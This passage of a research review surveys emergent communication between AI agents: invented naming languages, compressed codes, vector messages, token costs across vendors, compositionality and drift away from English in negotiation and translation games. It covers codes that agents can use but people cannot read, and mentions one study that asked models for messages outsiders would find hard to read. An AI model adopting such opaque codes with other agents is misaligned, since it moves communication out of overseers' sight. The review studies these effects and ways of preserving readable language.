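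These names grew longer while more of them became identical. That doesn't fit the usual explanation for why small networks also write long messages when length isn't penalised, which is that long messages are easier to tell apart. In the most systematic language, "ginupepi" meant two of the second shape in any colour, so its eight letters conveyed only shape and number. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the agents had no reason to save memory, because the whole vocabulary fitted easily into the prompt. They also suggest that an agent becomes more likely to produce a name after repeating it, much like the self-reinforcement in FiLex.

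In a follow-up study, *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025), 15 pairs of people played the game, and another 15 people played it with Llama. Pairs of models developed languages with less variety and more repeated names than pairs of people did. Languages from mixed pairs were closer to the human ones, so the models seem to have adapted to their human partners.

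### Asking for a shorter language

In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) used the prompt to limit message length. They tested four models that process both text and images: GPT-4o, Qwen2-VL 72B, Pixtral 12B and Llama 4 Maverick. The sender saw ten pictures and described one of them, and the receiver had to find it among the same ten, shown in a different order. The pictures were flags, everyday photographs or computer-generated scenes of simple solids. Each result is an average over 300 rounds.

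In the first condition, the sender used ordinary language with a limit on the number of words. Most of the models coined new words when they could use only one word, though nobody had asked them to.

| Model, one-word limit | New words, flags | Accuracy, flags | New words, solids | Accuracy, solids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46% | 78% | 64% | 50% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0% | 70% | 0% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 67% | 0% | 54% |
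| Pixtral | 75% | 9% | 55% | 11% |

With two words, the models almost stopped coining new ones, apart from Pixtral, whose rate on flags was still 12 per cent.

Carmeli and colleagues interpret this as models inventing words to communicate better under a tight limit, but the figures don't show that the new words helped. On the solids, GPT-4o did no better than Qwen2-VL and Maverick, which coined none. Pixtral coined many and did about as well as guessing, but it did no better with 100 words, so the new words were probably not its main problem. The limit also applied to words, not letters, so GPT-4o could get round it by joining words, as in "Surfdog" and "Laptopcat", which are still easy to read.

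In a second condition, the researchers told the sender to invent a concise language for the ten pictures before describing one. On flags, GPT-4o reached an accuracy of 0.89 with descriptions of about ten characters, compared with 0.79 for ordinary language. The invented language also did better on photographs at every length limit, but the researchers report no consistent advantage on the solids. Receivers that weren't told about the new language were 10 to 15 percentage points less accurate on flags and 30 to 40 points less accurate on the solids.

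These lengths don't include the word lists that define the language. GPT-4o's lists had 10.6 entries on average, about one per picture. In one, "Lionblade" meant a lion holding a sword. Each round used a different set of pictures, so the agents apparently used each list for only one description. A sender that shares its list therefore probably transmits much more text than it saves. If a list took 500 characters and shortened each description by 20, the sender would have to write 25 descriptions of the same pictures to save as many characters as the list added. The receiver also learns from a shared list how the sender interprets the other nine pictures, which may explain part of the gain in accuracy.

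The models invented these languages because the researchers asked them to, without any reward or further training. The experiment shows that GPT-4o can produce a compact code on request, but not that models tend to develop one when they work together. The same limit applies to a separate condition in which the researchers asked for messages that outsiders would find hard to read.

*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) describes a preference that a model learned from reward. The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning with a penalty on length, but never told it to be brief. It learned to leave out the optional "that" in sentences like "She said that he left", choosing the shorter form more than 98 per cent of the time at every penalty above zero. People use both forms, depending on the context. The researchers got this result when they trained the model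 without a common safeguard that keeps it close to its original behaviour. Both forms solved the task equally well, so even a small penalty could lead the model to prefer the shorter one.

### Rewarding success and brevity together

Shorter messages are often more likely to be misunderstood. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained models to handle this trade-off in a game that reuses the same four pictures, making each one the target five times. People who play such games soon shorten their descriptions, but earlier research had found that language models keep describing each picture in full.

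*From partners to populations* (2021) explains mathematically why people shorten their descriptions over repeated exchanges. At first, the speaker isn't sure which words the listener will understand, so a longer description is worth the extra effort. Each correct response makes the speaker more confident that one word would be enough. Once the short and long descriptions seem equally informative, the speaker chooses the short one because it takes less effort.

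Vaduguru and colleagues started with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. For each target, the speaker produced four descriptions, and a listener model guessed the picture from each. They then trained the speaker to prefer the shortest description that had led to a correct guess over any that were longer or had failed. If the descriptions have 12, 9, 5 and 3 words, and the listener guesses wrong only from the three-word one, the speaker learns to prefer the five-word description to the other three. Unlike a fixed penalty per symbol, this method never favours silence, because it never ranks a failed description above a successful one, however short.

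The training compared only descriptions of the same target at the same point in the game, so it never directly rewarded the speaker for using fewer words than it had earlier. Even so, in games with human listeners, descriptions of photographs became 41 per cent shorter as the game went on, while success rose by about 15 per cent. With tangrams, abstract figures with no standard names, descriptions became 29 per cent shorter and success rose by 27 per cent. The speaker reused words from its earlier descriptions and left out details the listener no longer needed.

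When the researchers trained the speaker for success alone, its messages grew 7 per cent longer over the game. Training it for brevity alone made the messages short, but a simulated listener's accuracy fell almost to chance, so the speaker needed both incentives. This supports the channel-cost explanation for models that already know English, because the shared history allowed shorter messages but the speaker shortened them only when training favoured brevity. The size of the effect varied with the model, and a speaker based on Pixtral shortened its messages by only 13 per cent, from 8.95 to 7.74 words.

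*Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026) extends this approach to negotiation and other social situations. Its training method generates revised versions of an agent's message, samples a partner's reply to each, and selects one by weighing progress towards the agent's goal against the number of tokens. On one benchmark, the trained agents used fewer tokens and reached their goals more often.

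### Auctions, compact formats and vectors

Designers can also save tokens by limiting which messages agents can send. In *Cost-Effective Communication* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), agents bid for the right to speak. A trained network estimates how much each message would help the team, and the bid is roughly this value divided by the message's length. The auction accepts the set of messages with the highest total bid that fits within a token budget. Training then reduces each winner's reward by the loss it causes the other bidders.

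Suppose the budget is 100 tokens, and agents A, B and C offer messages of 60, 40 and 50 tokens with bids of 5, 4 and 3. A and B win. Without A, the winners would be B and C, with bids totaling 7. With A, the only other winner is B, whose bid is 4, so A pays the difference of 3. Without B, A would still win and C still wouldn't fit, so B pays nothing. The price depends on what a message displaces, so even a long message can be free if it displaces nothing.

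Fan and colleagues report that their system used 6.25 million tokens on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with tens of millions for earlier methods. They built much of the agents' tendency to stay silent into the system, though they describe it as an emergent skill. Preset thresholds determine whether an agent sends a full message, a summary, keywords or nothing, based on the message's value relative to its length, which the agents learn to estimate more accurately.

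Other systems prescribe a more compact format. *What Should Agents Say?* reports that restructuring messages reduced token use by 38.7 per cent on average without reducing performance, and often improved it. But a compact format saves tokens only if the models can parse it reliably. Lee (2026), in *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays*, cites a benchmark in which compressed notation increased total token use by 8 to 11 per cent because parsing errors made the models retry.

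Some designers have agents send each other the vectors that models compute internally, instead of words. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews 18 such systems. Some send embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter a model. Others send hidden states, which are the outputs of a model's layers, or the key-value cache, a record of earlier text that the model keeps to avoid processing that text again. The sender can then skip writing some or all of the text, and the receiver can skip reading it.

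Liu compares the 15 to 17 bits that one token can carry with the more than 40,000 bits of raw capacity in a hidden state. The larger figure is an upper limit, and the receiver may use very little of that capacity. People can't read hidden states directly, and the receiving model usually needs an internal structure similar to the sender's. The pair therefore partly amounts to one large network, as do small networks that exchange real numbers.

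*HyLaT* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared text and vectors in discussions among three small Llama models. The models answered each question over two turns. In the hybrid version, each model sent six vectors in place of written reasoning and gave its answer in words. The table shows accuracy averaged over eight sets of questions.

| Messages | Tokens per question | Seconds per question | Accuracy |
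|---|---|---|---|
| English, no extra training | 1,247.5 | 13.15 | 49.5% |
| Text, after training | 505 | 5.47 | 58.4% |
| Vectors and text, after training | 72 | 1.47 | 57.8% |
| Vectors, with text in the final turn, after training | 57 | 0.70 | 56.2% |

The hybrid version used about 1,175 fewer tokens than untrained agents writing in English. Training on text alone produced 63 per cent of that saving, with slightly higher accuracy than the hybrid. Untrained agents asked to use compact, structured formats such as JSON or code used 1,718 tokens per question, more than they used in ordinary English.

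Token counts understate the resources that vectors use, because each vector contains thousands of numbers. Running time is a fairer measure, and it also fell sharply. But the designers decided how many vectors to send, so the reduction doesn't show that the agents learned to prefer short messages.

### Who benefits from a shorter message

In a signalling game, the sender and receiver usually share one reward, so a code that is efficient for the pair is efficient for both. But when agents from different companies communicate, the sender's company pays for writing a message and the receiver's pays for reading it, often again on every later turn. The two models may also split the same text into tokens differently, so a message that takes few tokens for one model can take many for the other.

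Lee compared token counts for 198 pairs of messages that had the same content in English and in compressed notation. The compressed versions took 9.5 per cent fewer tokens than the English ones on DeepSeek's model, but 5.6 per cent more on Anthropic's. Compression reversed which vendor's model needed fewer tokens in two pairs, Anthropic with Google and Alibaba with Mistral. Lee wrote the messages from templates and filled them with numbers, so the results may not apply to ordinary business messages.

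Lee then had pairs of models negotiate a purchase, in some cases after agreeing on a shorthand. GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed on a shorthand in 121 of 135 dialogues but reached a deal in only 9. These dialogues cost 52 per cent as much as those in English, mainly because they ended after an average of 10.8 turns instead of 17.6. The 118 English dialogues produced only one deal, so the shorthand was probably not the main reason for the failures.

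In dialogues with a ready-made shorthand, each side's cost per turn was only about 5 per cent lower than in English. Lee calculates that, at that rate, a negotiation would have to last 20 to 70 turns to recover the cost of agreeing on a shorthand. The number depends on the company and on how much of the earlier conversation its vendor stores and charges for at a discount.

With another pair of models, dialogues that began with an attempt to agree on a shorthand cost the company using Claude Haiku 20 per cent less than dialogues in English, but the bill for the company using Qwen Flash hardly changed. If the discount applied to 90 per cent of the earlier conversation, the Haiku company would save 34 per cent and the Qwen company would pay 7 per cent more. The dialogues also differed in length and outcome, so the shorthand alone may not explain these differences. Still, separate bills can create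 a conflict. If a shorthand saves one company three cents per conversation and costs the other an extra cent, it is efficient for the two together, but the second company has no reason to accept it unless the first compensates it.

A short message can also be harder to understand. In Carmeli and colleagues' study, 15 people who had not learned GPT-4o's invented language tried to identify flags from one-word descriptions in it. They were right 43 per cent of the time, while a GPT-4o receiver that had not seen the sender's word list was right 71 per cent of the time. But in Vaduguru and colleagues' study, by the last time a picture came up, people responded faster to the speaker trained for both success and brevity than to the one trained for success alone. This is probably because the first speaker's training rejected any short description that the listener model misunderstood, and that model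 had learned from descriptions written by people.

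## Why a code can be opaque without being efficient

A code can be opaque, meaning that agents can use it but outsiders can't read it, without being short or economical. People had trouble reading the one-word descriptions that GPT-4o invented, but the word limit need not be the cause. When length carries no penalty, small networks produce messages of nearly 30 symbols that are just as unreadable, and most of those symbols don't affect the answer. A simpler explanation for opacity is that training rewards agents for communicating successfully with each other, whether or not anyone else can read their messages.

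### Many codes, one reward

In the basic signalling game, both players score for a correct act, whichever symbol led to it. With two inputs and two symbols, there are two successful codes, which *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) illustrates. Message 0 can stand for the first input and message 1 for the second, or the other way round. With n inputs and n symbols, the sender can give the first input any of n symbols, the second any of the remaining n − 1, and so on. The number of successful codes is therefore

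n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 2 × 1

This gives 24 codes for four inputs and about 10⁸⁹ for 64, and all of them earn full reward.

Before training, symbols 17 and 40 are interchangeable. If a researcher swapped them in both networks at that point, the agents would learn the same code with those two symbols swapped. Each of the n! codes is therefore equally likely, and chance determines which one the agents learn.

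Readable codes are rare. Suppose the 64 inputs are objects with one of four shapes, four colours and four styles, and each message has three symbols from an alphabet of four. In the most readable codes, each position represents one attribute. There are 3! ways to assign attributes to positions, and 4! ways to assign symbols to values in each position, which makes 6 × 24³ = 82,944 codes. That is fewer than one in 10⁸⁴ of the successful codes. Yet every successful code uses three symbols per message and transmits 6 bits if the objects are equally common, so the readable codes are as efficient as the others.

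Networks tend to respond to similar inputs in similar ways, so training is more likely to produce a readable code than a random choice among these structured and unstructured codes would be. In experiments, though, this tendency is often too weak to produce one.

The choice of partners also affects which codes survive. *Spontaneous emergence of groups and signaling diversity in dynamic networks* (2022) finds that, in the two-input game, all agents in large populations that mix at random settle on one of the two codes. When agents in its model choose their own partners, they can maintain combinations of the two codes that don't last under random mixing.

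A code can become less arbitrary when some messages take more energy to send than others. In *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021) studied agents whose messages use energy, as a robot's gestures do. Suppose three meanings have probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and three gestures use 1, 2 and 3 units of energy. Of the six possible codes, only the one that gives lower-energy gestures to more common meanings has the lowest average energy use, about 1.67 units. Agents that have never met can each work out this code if they know the energies and probabilities, so pressure for efficiency makes the code easier for strangers to understand. If all the gestures used the same energy, all six codes would be equally efficient.

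### How a limited vocabulary can make a code readable

In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) used 64 objects like those in the example to find out when agents name attributes one by one. One agent saw the object, and the other questioned it over several rounds. Each question and answer was a single symbol. *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026), a review of about ten years of research, describes how the answering agent's vocabulary and memory affected the code.

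When the agents had enough symbols to give each of the 64 objects its own, they learned the training objects as an unstructured list and usually failed on new combinations of familiar attributes. The researchers then cut the answering agent's vocabulary to 12 symbols, one for each shape, colour and style. But the agent could remember its earlier answers, and it used the same symbol with different meanings depending on what it had already said. Two answers in a row from 12 symbols allow 144 combinations, more than twice the number of objects, so the agents could still memorise much of the training set.

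The code became readable when the researchers both limited the vocabulary and erased the answering agent's memory after each round. An agent that can't remember its earlier answers can't make a symbol's meaning depend on them. Each symbol then stood for one attribute, and the agents described most new combinations correctly.

These codes are compositional, which means that the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. Bailey and colleagues conclude that agents develop such codes only if they have fewer symbols than meanings to express. Limiting vocabulary is a form of economy, and here it made the code easier to read.

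Penalising long messages seems to make codes less compositional, since a compositional message needs room for several parts. Bailey and colleagues compare two studies that added terms to the reward to discourage agents from using many different symbols. In Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), the codes became more compositional. In Luna and colleagues (2020), the reward also penalised long messages, and agents got worse at describing new combinations of shape and colour. Bailey and colleagues think the length penalty probably explains the difference.

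### Symbols that do not name objects

Kottur and colleagues' agents received shape, colour and style as separate inputs, so a person trying to read their code knew what the symbols might refer to. Photographs aren't divided into attributes this way. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, repeated Lazaridou and colleagues' photograph game with 100 different random starts. The agents received each photograph as 4,096 numbers produced by an existing image-recognition network. They learned to communicate in 96 of the runs.

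The researchers wanted to know whether the agents grouped pictures the way people do. For every pair of pictures, they measured how similar the sender's internal representations were, did the same for the receiver and the original input, and calculated how strongly these sets of similarities correlated. In successful runs, the correlation between sender and receiver was 0.98, but each agent's correlation with the input was only 0.33. In the four failed runs, the correlation between sender and receiver was much lower, at 0.39, and the agents stayed closer to the input.

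After training, the agents represented the pictures in much the same way as each other, but not as people see them. Two pictures of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input but −0.27 in the sender's representations, while the similarity between a picture of a cabin in a field and one of a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the numbers for each picture with random ones. The agents still chose the target 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the researchers switched which of the two random inputs was the target, the sender's most likely symbol changed in more than 99 per cent of cases. The sender therefore seems to have used symbols to compare the two inputs, as a person might say "the brighter one", rather than to name what either showed.

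In a second version of the game, the sender and receiver saw different photographs of the same two kinds of object, so they could no longer succeed by comparing details of a particular picture. Only 19 of 100 runs succeeded. Agents from the best run scored 83 per cent in this version and 87 per cent on random inputs.

Success on random inputs shows that the agents could communicate without concepts, but their messages about photographs may still have contained information about the objects. Agents trained on identical photographs scored 72 per cent when the receiver saw different photographs of the same kinds, so the messages must have carried some of that information. In the second version, the sender's representations of pictures from the same broad class, such as mammals or furniture, even became slightly more alike. Bouchacourt and Baroni's claim that the representations do not capture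 conceptual properties at all is therefore too strong, at least for that version.

The agents' input also limits what the result can show. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) points out that researchers who use a fixed image network learn how a code relates to that network's output, but not how communication and visual perception affect each other.

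Kharitonov and colleagues' argument about saving information can explain why the agents compared pictures instead of naming objects, but not why people can't recognise what the symbols refer to. Many low-level features would distinguish the pictures equally well, and an outsider can't easily tell which ones the agents use.

*The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) compares such a code to a hash, a short string that a computer calculates from a file. A hash can identify a picture without describing anything in it. The study looks for conditions that lead agents to communicate about what the pictures show, using a harder game in which the receiver has to pick the target from 128 pictures.

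### Habits that only one partner shares

Even when agents communicate about simple attributes, their code may be hard for anyone else to learn. Rita, Tallec and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, traced part of this problem to co-adaptation, where partners trained together develop habits that work only between them. They studied a game in which the receiver must reconstruct the sender's input, and split the training loss into two parts.

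Let p(x) be the probability of input x, and π(m|x) the probability that the sender uses message m for it. For any sender, there is a best possible receiver, ρ*, which works out how likely each input is once it has read the message:

ρ*(x|m) = p(x) π(m|x) / Σ p(x′) π(m|x′)

The sum runs over all inputs x′. If ρ is the actual receiver, the loss is

L = H(X|M) + E[D(ρ*(·|m) ‖ ρ(·|m))]

The first term, the information loss, is the uncertainty about the input that even the best receiver would have after reading the message. It is zero when each message refers to only one input. The second term, the co-adaptation loss, measures how far the actual receiver's probabilities are from the best receiver's. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, and E averages it over messages.

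Suppose there are four equally common inputs. If the sender uses a different message for each, but the receiver hasn't learned what the messages mean and guesses evenly, the information loss is 0 bits and the co-adaptation loss is 2 bits. If the sender uses one message for every input and the receiver guesses evenly, the information loss is 2 bits and the co-adaptation loss is 0. The total loss is the same, but a better receiver would reduce it only in the first case, since the second requires a better code.

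Any of the n! codes reduces the information loss to zero, so that loss can't favour a readable one. The co-adaptation loss can, because it pushes the sender towards messages that the receiver can easily interpret. Rita and colleagues varied the weight of the co-adaptation loss in the sender's training. Accuracy on new objects was 15 percentage points higher with the usual weight than with a weight of zero.

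But the co-adaptation loss also led the agents to overfit to their training objects. The objects had six attributes with ten possible values each, or a million combinations, and the agents trained on only 4,000. By the end of training, the information loss was close to zero even for new objects, so each message still identified its object. The co-adaptation loss kept falling for the training objects but rose for new ones. The receiver had learned to interpret messages about the training objects in ways that didn't work for others, and the sender was adapting to those interpretations.

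Rita and colleagues therefore replaced the receiver with an untrained one after every update to the sender. They trained each new receiver only until it stopped improving on a separate set of objects. They also tried two alternatives. In one, they trained each new receiver for a fixed number of steps. In the other, they kept the same receiver but applied standard methods against memorisation.

To compare the resulting codes, the researchers taught each one to a fresh receiver and measured how well the receiver reconstructed the attributes of new objects. They also calculated topographic similarity, the correlation between how alike two objects are and how alike their messages are.

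| Receiver during training | Score on new objects | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Same receiver throughout | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Same receiver, best standard method | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| New receiver each time, stopped early | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| New receiver each time, best fixed number of steps | 0.95 | 0.42 |

When new receivers trained for more than about 250 steps between updates, they did well on the training objects but their codes generalised badly. Applying the standard methods to the sender instead of the receiver didn't bring similar improvements.

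These experiments separate opacity from efficiency unusually well. Messages could have up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of ten, which allowed far more messages than there were objects, and training did not penalize length. The researchers made the codes more structured and easier for a newcomer to learn without adding such a penalty.

The method also helped with photographs, raising the score on new pictures from 0.51 to 0.64 when agents trained on a hundredth of a large image collection. But codes that generalised better no longer had higher topographic similarity, perhaps because this measure doesn't capture the structure of codes for images.

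### New partners and new learners

If agents develop private habits with one partner, having many partners should discourage those habits. This seems to happen among people, who develop more systematic languages in larger groups. Galke and Raviv explain that people in a large group find it hard to remember a separate variant for each partner, so they come to prefer expressions that are easy to learn and generalise. But neural networks have enough memory to keep many variants, and larger populations of them don't consistently develop more structured codes.

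Researchers have partly restored the effect of group size in two ways. One team gave each agent a different learning rate. Another tied each sender to a receiver to form a single agent that could both write and read. In both cases, larger populations developed more structured codes, which suggests that the number of partners matters only under some training conditions.

Introducing new learners has a more reliable effect. Bailey and colleagues describe 2019 experiments by Li and Bowling in which codes became more compositional when the researchers periodically replaced receivers with untrained ones. The effect was strongest when they replaced all the receivers at once. New receivers also learned the more compositional codes faster, so a sender whose receivers are regularly replaced does better with such a code. Replacing receivers also removes the private habits they have developed, as in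 Rita and colleagues' experiments.

Work with people supports a similar explanation. *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* (Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues, 2015) attributes the structure of language to two opposing pressures. A language has to be simple enough to learn, but it must also distinguish between meanings. One word for all 64 objects would be easy to learn but useless, while 64 unrelated names would distinguish every object but be hard to memorise. Twelve words for shapes, colours and styles satisfy both requirements.

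Compression in this sense reduces how much a learner has to memorise, even if it makes each message longer. Naming the whole object takes one word, while describing its shape, colour and style takes three. The longer message is easier for an outsider to interpret, because someone who has learned the 12 words can understand it even if they have never heard the object mentioned. In experiments that Galke and Raviv review, adults who learned more structured artificial languages tended to describe new meanings the same way as learners they had never met.

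### When a code only looks unstructured

Some codes may have more structure than researchers can detect. Topographic similarity, one of the two most common measures of compositionality, is high when similar meanings have similar messages. "My dog is large" and "He is big, my hound" mean nearly the same but have few words in common, so a language with many synonyms or a free word order gets a low score. Bailey and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Conklin and Smith, who argue that neural networks reliably develop compositional codes once researchers allow for this variation.

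The other common measure is whether agents can communicate about new combinations of familiar attributes. Success at this doesn't show that a code is compositional either, because some codes that score low on compositionality still generalise well. Agents may also build messages systematically from features that people don't perceive. Such a code would be compositional but opaque, so even a perfect measure of structure wouldn't show whether a person could read it.

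The evidence on what makes codes compositional also comes from a narrow range of agents. Bailey and colleagues report that most of the senders in the studies they reviewed had fewer than about six million parameters, and that researchers have hardly tested transformers. The one study they cite on the effect of size found no point at which networks became too large for compositional codes to emerge, although larger networks might be expected to memorise unstructured codes more easily. Language models are hard to use for studying how compositional codes first arise, because they have already learned human languages before they exchange a message.

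## How English changes when agents are rewarded only for the task

Agents that start with English don't have to invent a code, but training may still change their English. The best-known example is a pair of negotiating agents that Facebook's researchers built in 2017. The researchers' own account is much less dramatic than the news reports, which said that the agents had invented a faster language and that Facebook had shut them down.

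### The negotiating agents of 2017

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to bargain in English over a few books, hats and balls. Each agent had its own private values for the items and scored 10 points if it got everything it valued. If they failed to agree, both scored zero. The networks first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. They then practised with each other and learned from their scores through REINFORCE.

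When the researchers updated both agents during this practice, the agents' language diverged from human language. They prevented this by freezing one agent after it had learned to imitate people, and by training the other again on the human dialogues after every four updates from reward. The learning agent could still negotiate with people, and it averaged 7.1 points to its frozen partner's 4.2.

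That summer, International Business Times' *Facebook shuts down AI experiment after chatbots start speaking* claimed that the software "had learned a quicker way to communicate". In one exchange, an agent called Bob began a message with "i can i i". Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017) said that the reports of a shutdown were wrong and that the researchers had only reprogrammed the agents. Mike Lewis said the team wanted "bots who could talk to people", and The Independent reported that the researchers had not panicked.

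Nobody seems to have measured whether the odd messages were quicker. The paper gives no examples, lengths or scores for the pair that learned together. A message that repeats "i" doesn't look like shorthand, although the repetition may have meant something to the other agent. The Week's *Facebook shuts down experiment after AI invents own language* quotes a simpler explanation from Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers: "There was no reward to sticking to English language." The missing reward explains why the agents could depart from English, but it doesn't show whether they gained anything by doing so.

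### How success can rise while English changes

Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, worked out how this can happen in a very small game. The sender sees a triangle or a square and sends either "push red" or "push blue". The receiver should push the red button for a triangle and the blue one for a square. Let s be the probability that the sender picks the right message in English, and r the probability that the receiver does what the message says. The pair succeeds with probability

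P = sr + (1 − s)(1 − r)

The first term covers rounds in which both agents follow English, and the second covers rounds in which both reverse it. The pair always succeeds if s and r are both 1 or both 0.

The sender uses English words with their normal meanings with probability s, and the receiver interprets them that way with probability r. Training changes s in proportion to r − ½, and r in proportion to s − ½. Jacob and colleagues prove that whenever s + r starts below 1, the agents end up with the reversed code, in which "push red" makes the receiver push blue. Suppose s starts at 0.3 and r at 0.6. Both agents use the normal meanings 18 per cent of the time and both reverse them 28 per cent of the time, so they succeed 46 per cent of the time. The sender's tendency to reverse English is stronger than the receiver's tendency to follow it, so the receiver eventually adapts to the sender,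 and success rises steadily to 100 per cent.

If the researchers instead freeze the receiver at 0.6, s can only rise, and the sender learns to use the messages as English does. But the pair then succeeds only 60 per cent of the time, because the receiver can't improve. So freezing one partner can lower the task score even when English is as good as any other code.

In this model, agents that already understand each other well in English don't tend to drift from it, because training pushes both probabilities towards 1. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, saw something similar in a game with 3,125 objects. They taught the agents a ready-made code from only ten examples, because agents given more examples solved the game in that code and there was no drift to study. A real language leaves more room for change because it usually has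 several equally good ways to say the same thing.

Researchers in this area call any departure from English "language drift", even if it improves the agents' score. If a departure makes no difference to the reward, it is a by-product of training, and requiring agents to use English should not lower their score. But if a private code is more compact or more precise than English, agents that have to use English should do worse at the task.

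### Translation through English

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) uses a game that makes both sides of this comparison easy to measure. The sender translates a French picture caption into English, and the receiver translates the English into German. Both agents had already learned to translate by training on transcripts of talks. In the game, the sender's reward depended only on the probability the receiver assigned to the correct German caption, so the agents could change the English freely.

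The researchers used BLEU to compare the agents' English and German with human translations of every caption. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one. The German score measures how well the agents did the task, and the English score measures how far they had moved from English.

| Training | German score | English score |
|---|---|---|
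| Before playing the game | 16.30 | 27.18 |
| Only the receiver learns | 22.37 | 27.18 |
| Both learn, task reward only | 24.51 | 12.38 |
| Both learn, with a reward for fluent English | 27.67 | 23.60 |
| Both learn, with rewards for fluency and for matching the picture | 28.08 | 24.75 |

Constraining the agents to English raised their German score by more than three points. Part of this gain may come from extra data, because the language model used to score fluency was trained partly on picture captions. But even a model trained only on Wikipedia text raised the German score to 26.88, so the constraint itself probably helped. Freezing the sender lowered the score by about two points compared with training both agents on the task alone. But a frozen sender can't adapt from talks to captions, so this drop doesn't show that English was a handicap.

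The changed messages were not compact either. Without a length limit, they became extremely long, because the sender had no incentive to stop and tended to repeat the same symbol. Lee and colleagues therefore limited each message to the length of the French caption. Even then, a message about an old man looking at a table ended with "table" several times in a row. The sender dropped many small grammatical words, as people do in telegrams, but filled the space with repetition.

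One change looks like pure drift. In one run, the sender used "punk" in 15 of the 35 messages where the human translation had "child", and the receiver learned to translate it as the German word for child. "Punk" is only one letter shorter than "child", and no training example had linked the two words.

A reward for fluency can't prevent such changes by itself, because the two agents can use a fluent sentence to mean anything. Lee and colleagues give the example of a sender that says "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion. They made this harder by adding a second reward, based on another network's judgment of whether the English matched the picture. They found no swaps like "punk" for "child" in agents trained with both rewards.

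### Relearning from a teacher

Lu and colleagues tried to preserve English in the same translation game without a separate judge of fluency or meaning. Their method, seeded iterated learning, repeats four steps:

1. Copy both agents. The copied sender becomes the teacher, and the original sender becomes the student.
2. Train the teacher and the copied receiver on the task for 4,000 updates.
3. Have the teacher translate French captions, and train the student to imitate its English for 200 updates.
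4. Train the original receiver with the student for 300 updates, keeping the student fixed.

The short imitation phase is meant to pass on the regular patterns in the teacher's English but not the odd ones. The student starts from the previous student, whose English is still good, so it doesn't have to relearn the language. As evidence that this works, the researchers report that a separate language model usually assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's.

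They compared this method with several others. One mixed the task reward with continued practice on the original human translations, at different weights.

| Training | German score | English score |
|---|---|---|
| Before playing the game | 15.68 | 29.39 |
| Only the receiver learns | 22.02 | 29.39 |
| Both learn, task reward only | 27.11 | 14.50 |
| The same, with a limit on message length | 26.94 | 23.41 |
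| Practice on human translations, weight 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 |
| Practice on human translations, weight 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.40 |

Seeded iterated learning kept the English score at its original level and gave the best German score. Practice on human translations at the lower weight also preserved English, without lowering the German score. At the higher weight, it lowered the German score by about 2.5 points compared with training on the task alone. The translations came from talks, so heavy practice on them may have made the agents worse at captions. The drop could therefore come from the practice material as much as from preserving English.

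The length limit lowered the German score by only 0.17 points, so the extra words in unrestricted messages barely helped with the task. The limit raised the English score by about nine points, partly because BLEU penalizes a translation for words that the human version doesn't contain.

When the researchers stopped the relearning partway through training, the English score dropped sharply while the German score kept rising. Relearning therefore has to continue for as long as the agents train on the task to preserve their English. Agents that continued relearning reached a higher German score than those trained only on the task, so the rising German score doesn't show that moving away from English helped.

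People's judgements broadly agreed with the English scores. People who saw the French caption and two English versions preferred the original agents' English to the drifted English in 75 per cent of comparisons. They preferred the relearned English to the original in 60 per cent, but there were too few comparisons to rule out chance.

### English words with private meanings

BLEU can show that agents have stopped writing normal English, but agents can also keep the words and change how they interpret them. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, distinguish three kinds of drift:

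- **Structural drift** makes messages less fluent or grammatical, as in "it is camping camping".
- **Semantic drift** makes words a poor fit for what they describe, as when a sender used "tree" for the ground.
- **Pragmatic drift** makes the receiver understand a message differently from a person.

The researchers studied a game in which a sender described one of two similar cartoon scenes and a receiver had to choose the scene described. Most senders first learned to write captions from human examples. The researchers then tested each sender with its training partner and with people.

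| Sender | Success with its partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Captions only, no task reward | 77% | 78% |
| Task reward only, starting from captions | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving English | 79% | 69% |
| Chooses among a frozen model's captions | 92% | 81% |
| The same, using a model of how the receiver will respond | 83% | 86% |
| Code learned from scratch | 98% | 50% |

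The penalty for departing from English lowered accuracy with the partner by three percentage points and raised it with people by seven. The code learned from scratch did best with its partner, but people who tried to use it did no better than guessing. These results don't fairly compare English with a private code, because the sender that learned from scratch saw both pictures and chose from 100 symbols, whereas the first three senders in the table saw only the target and chose from 2,685 words.

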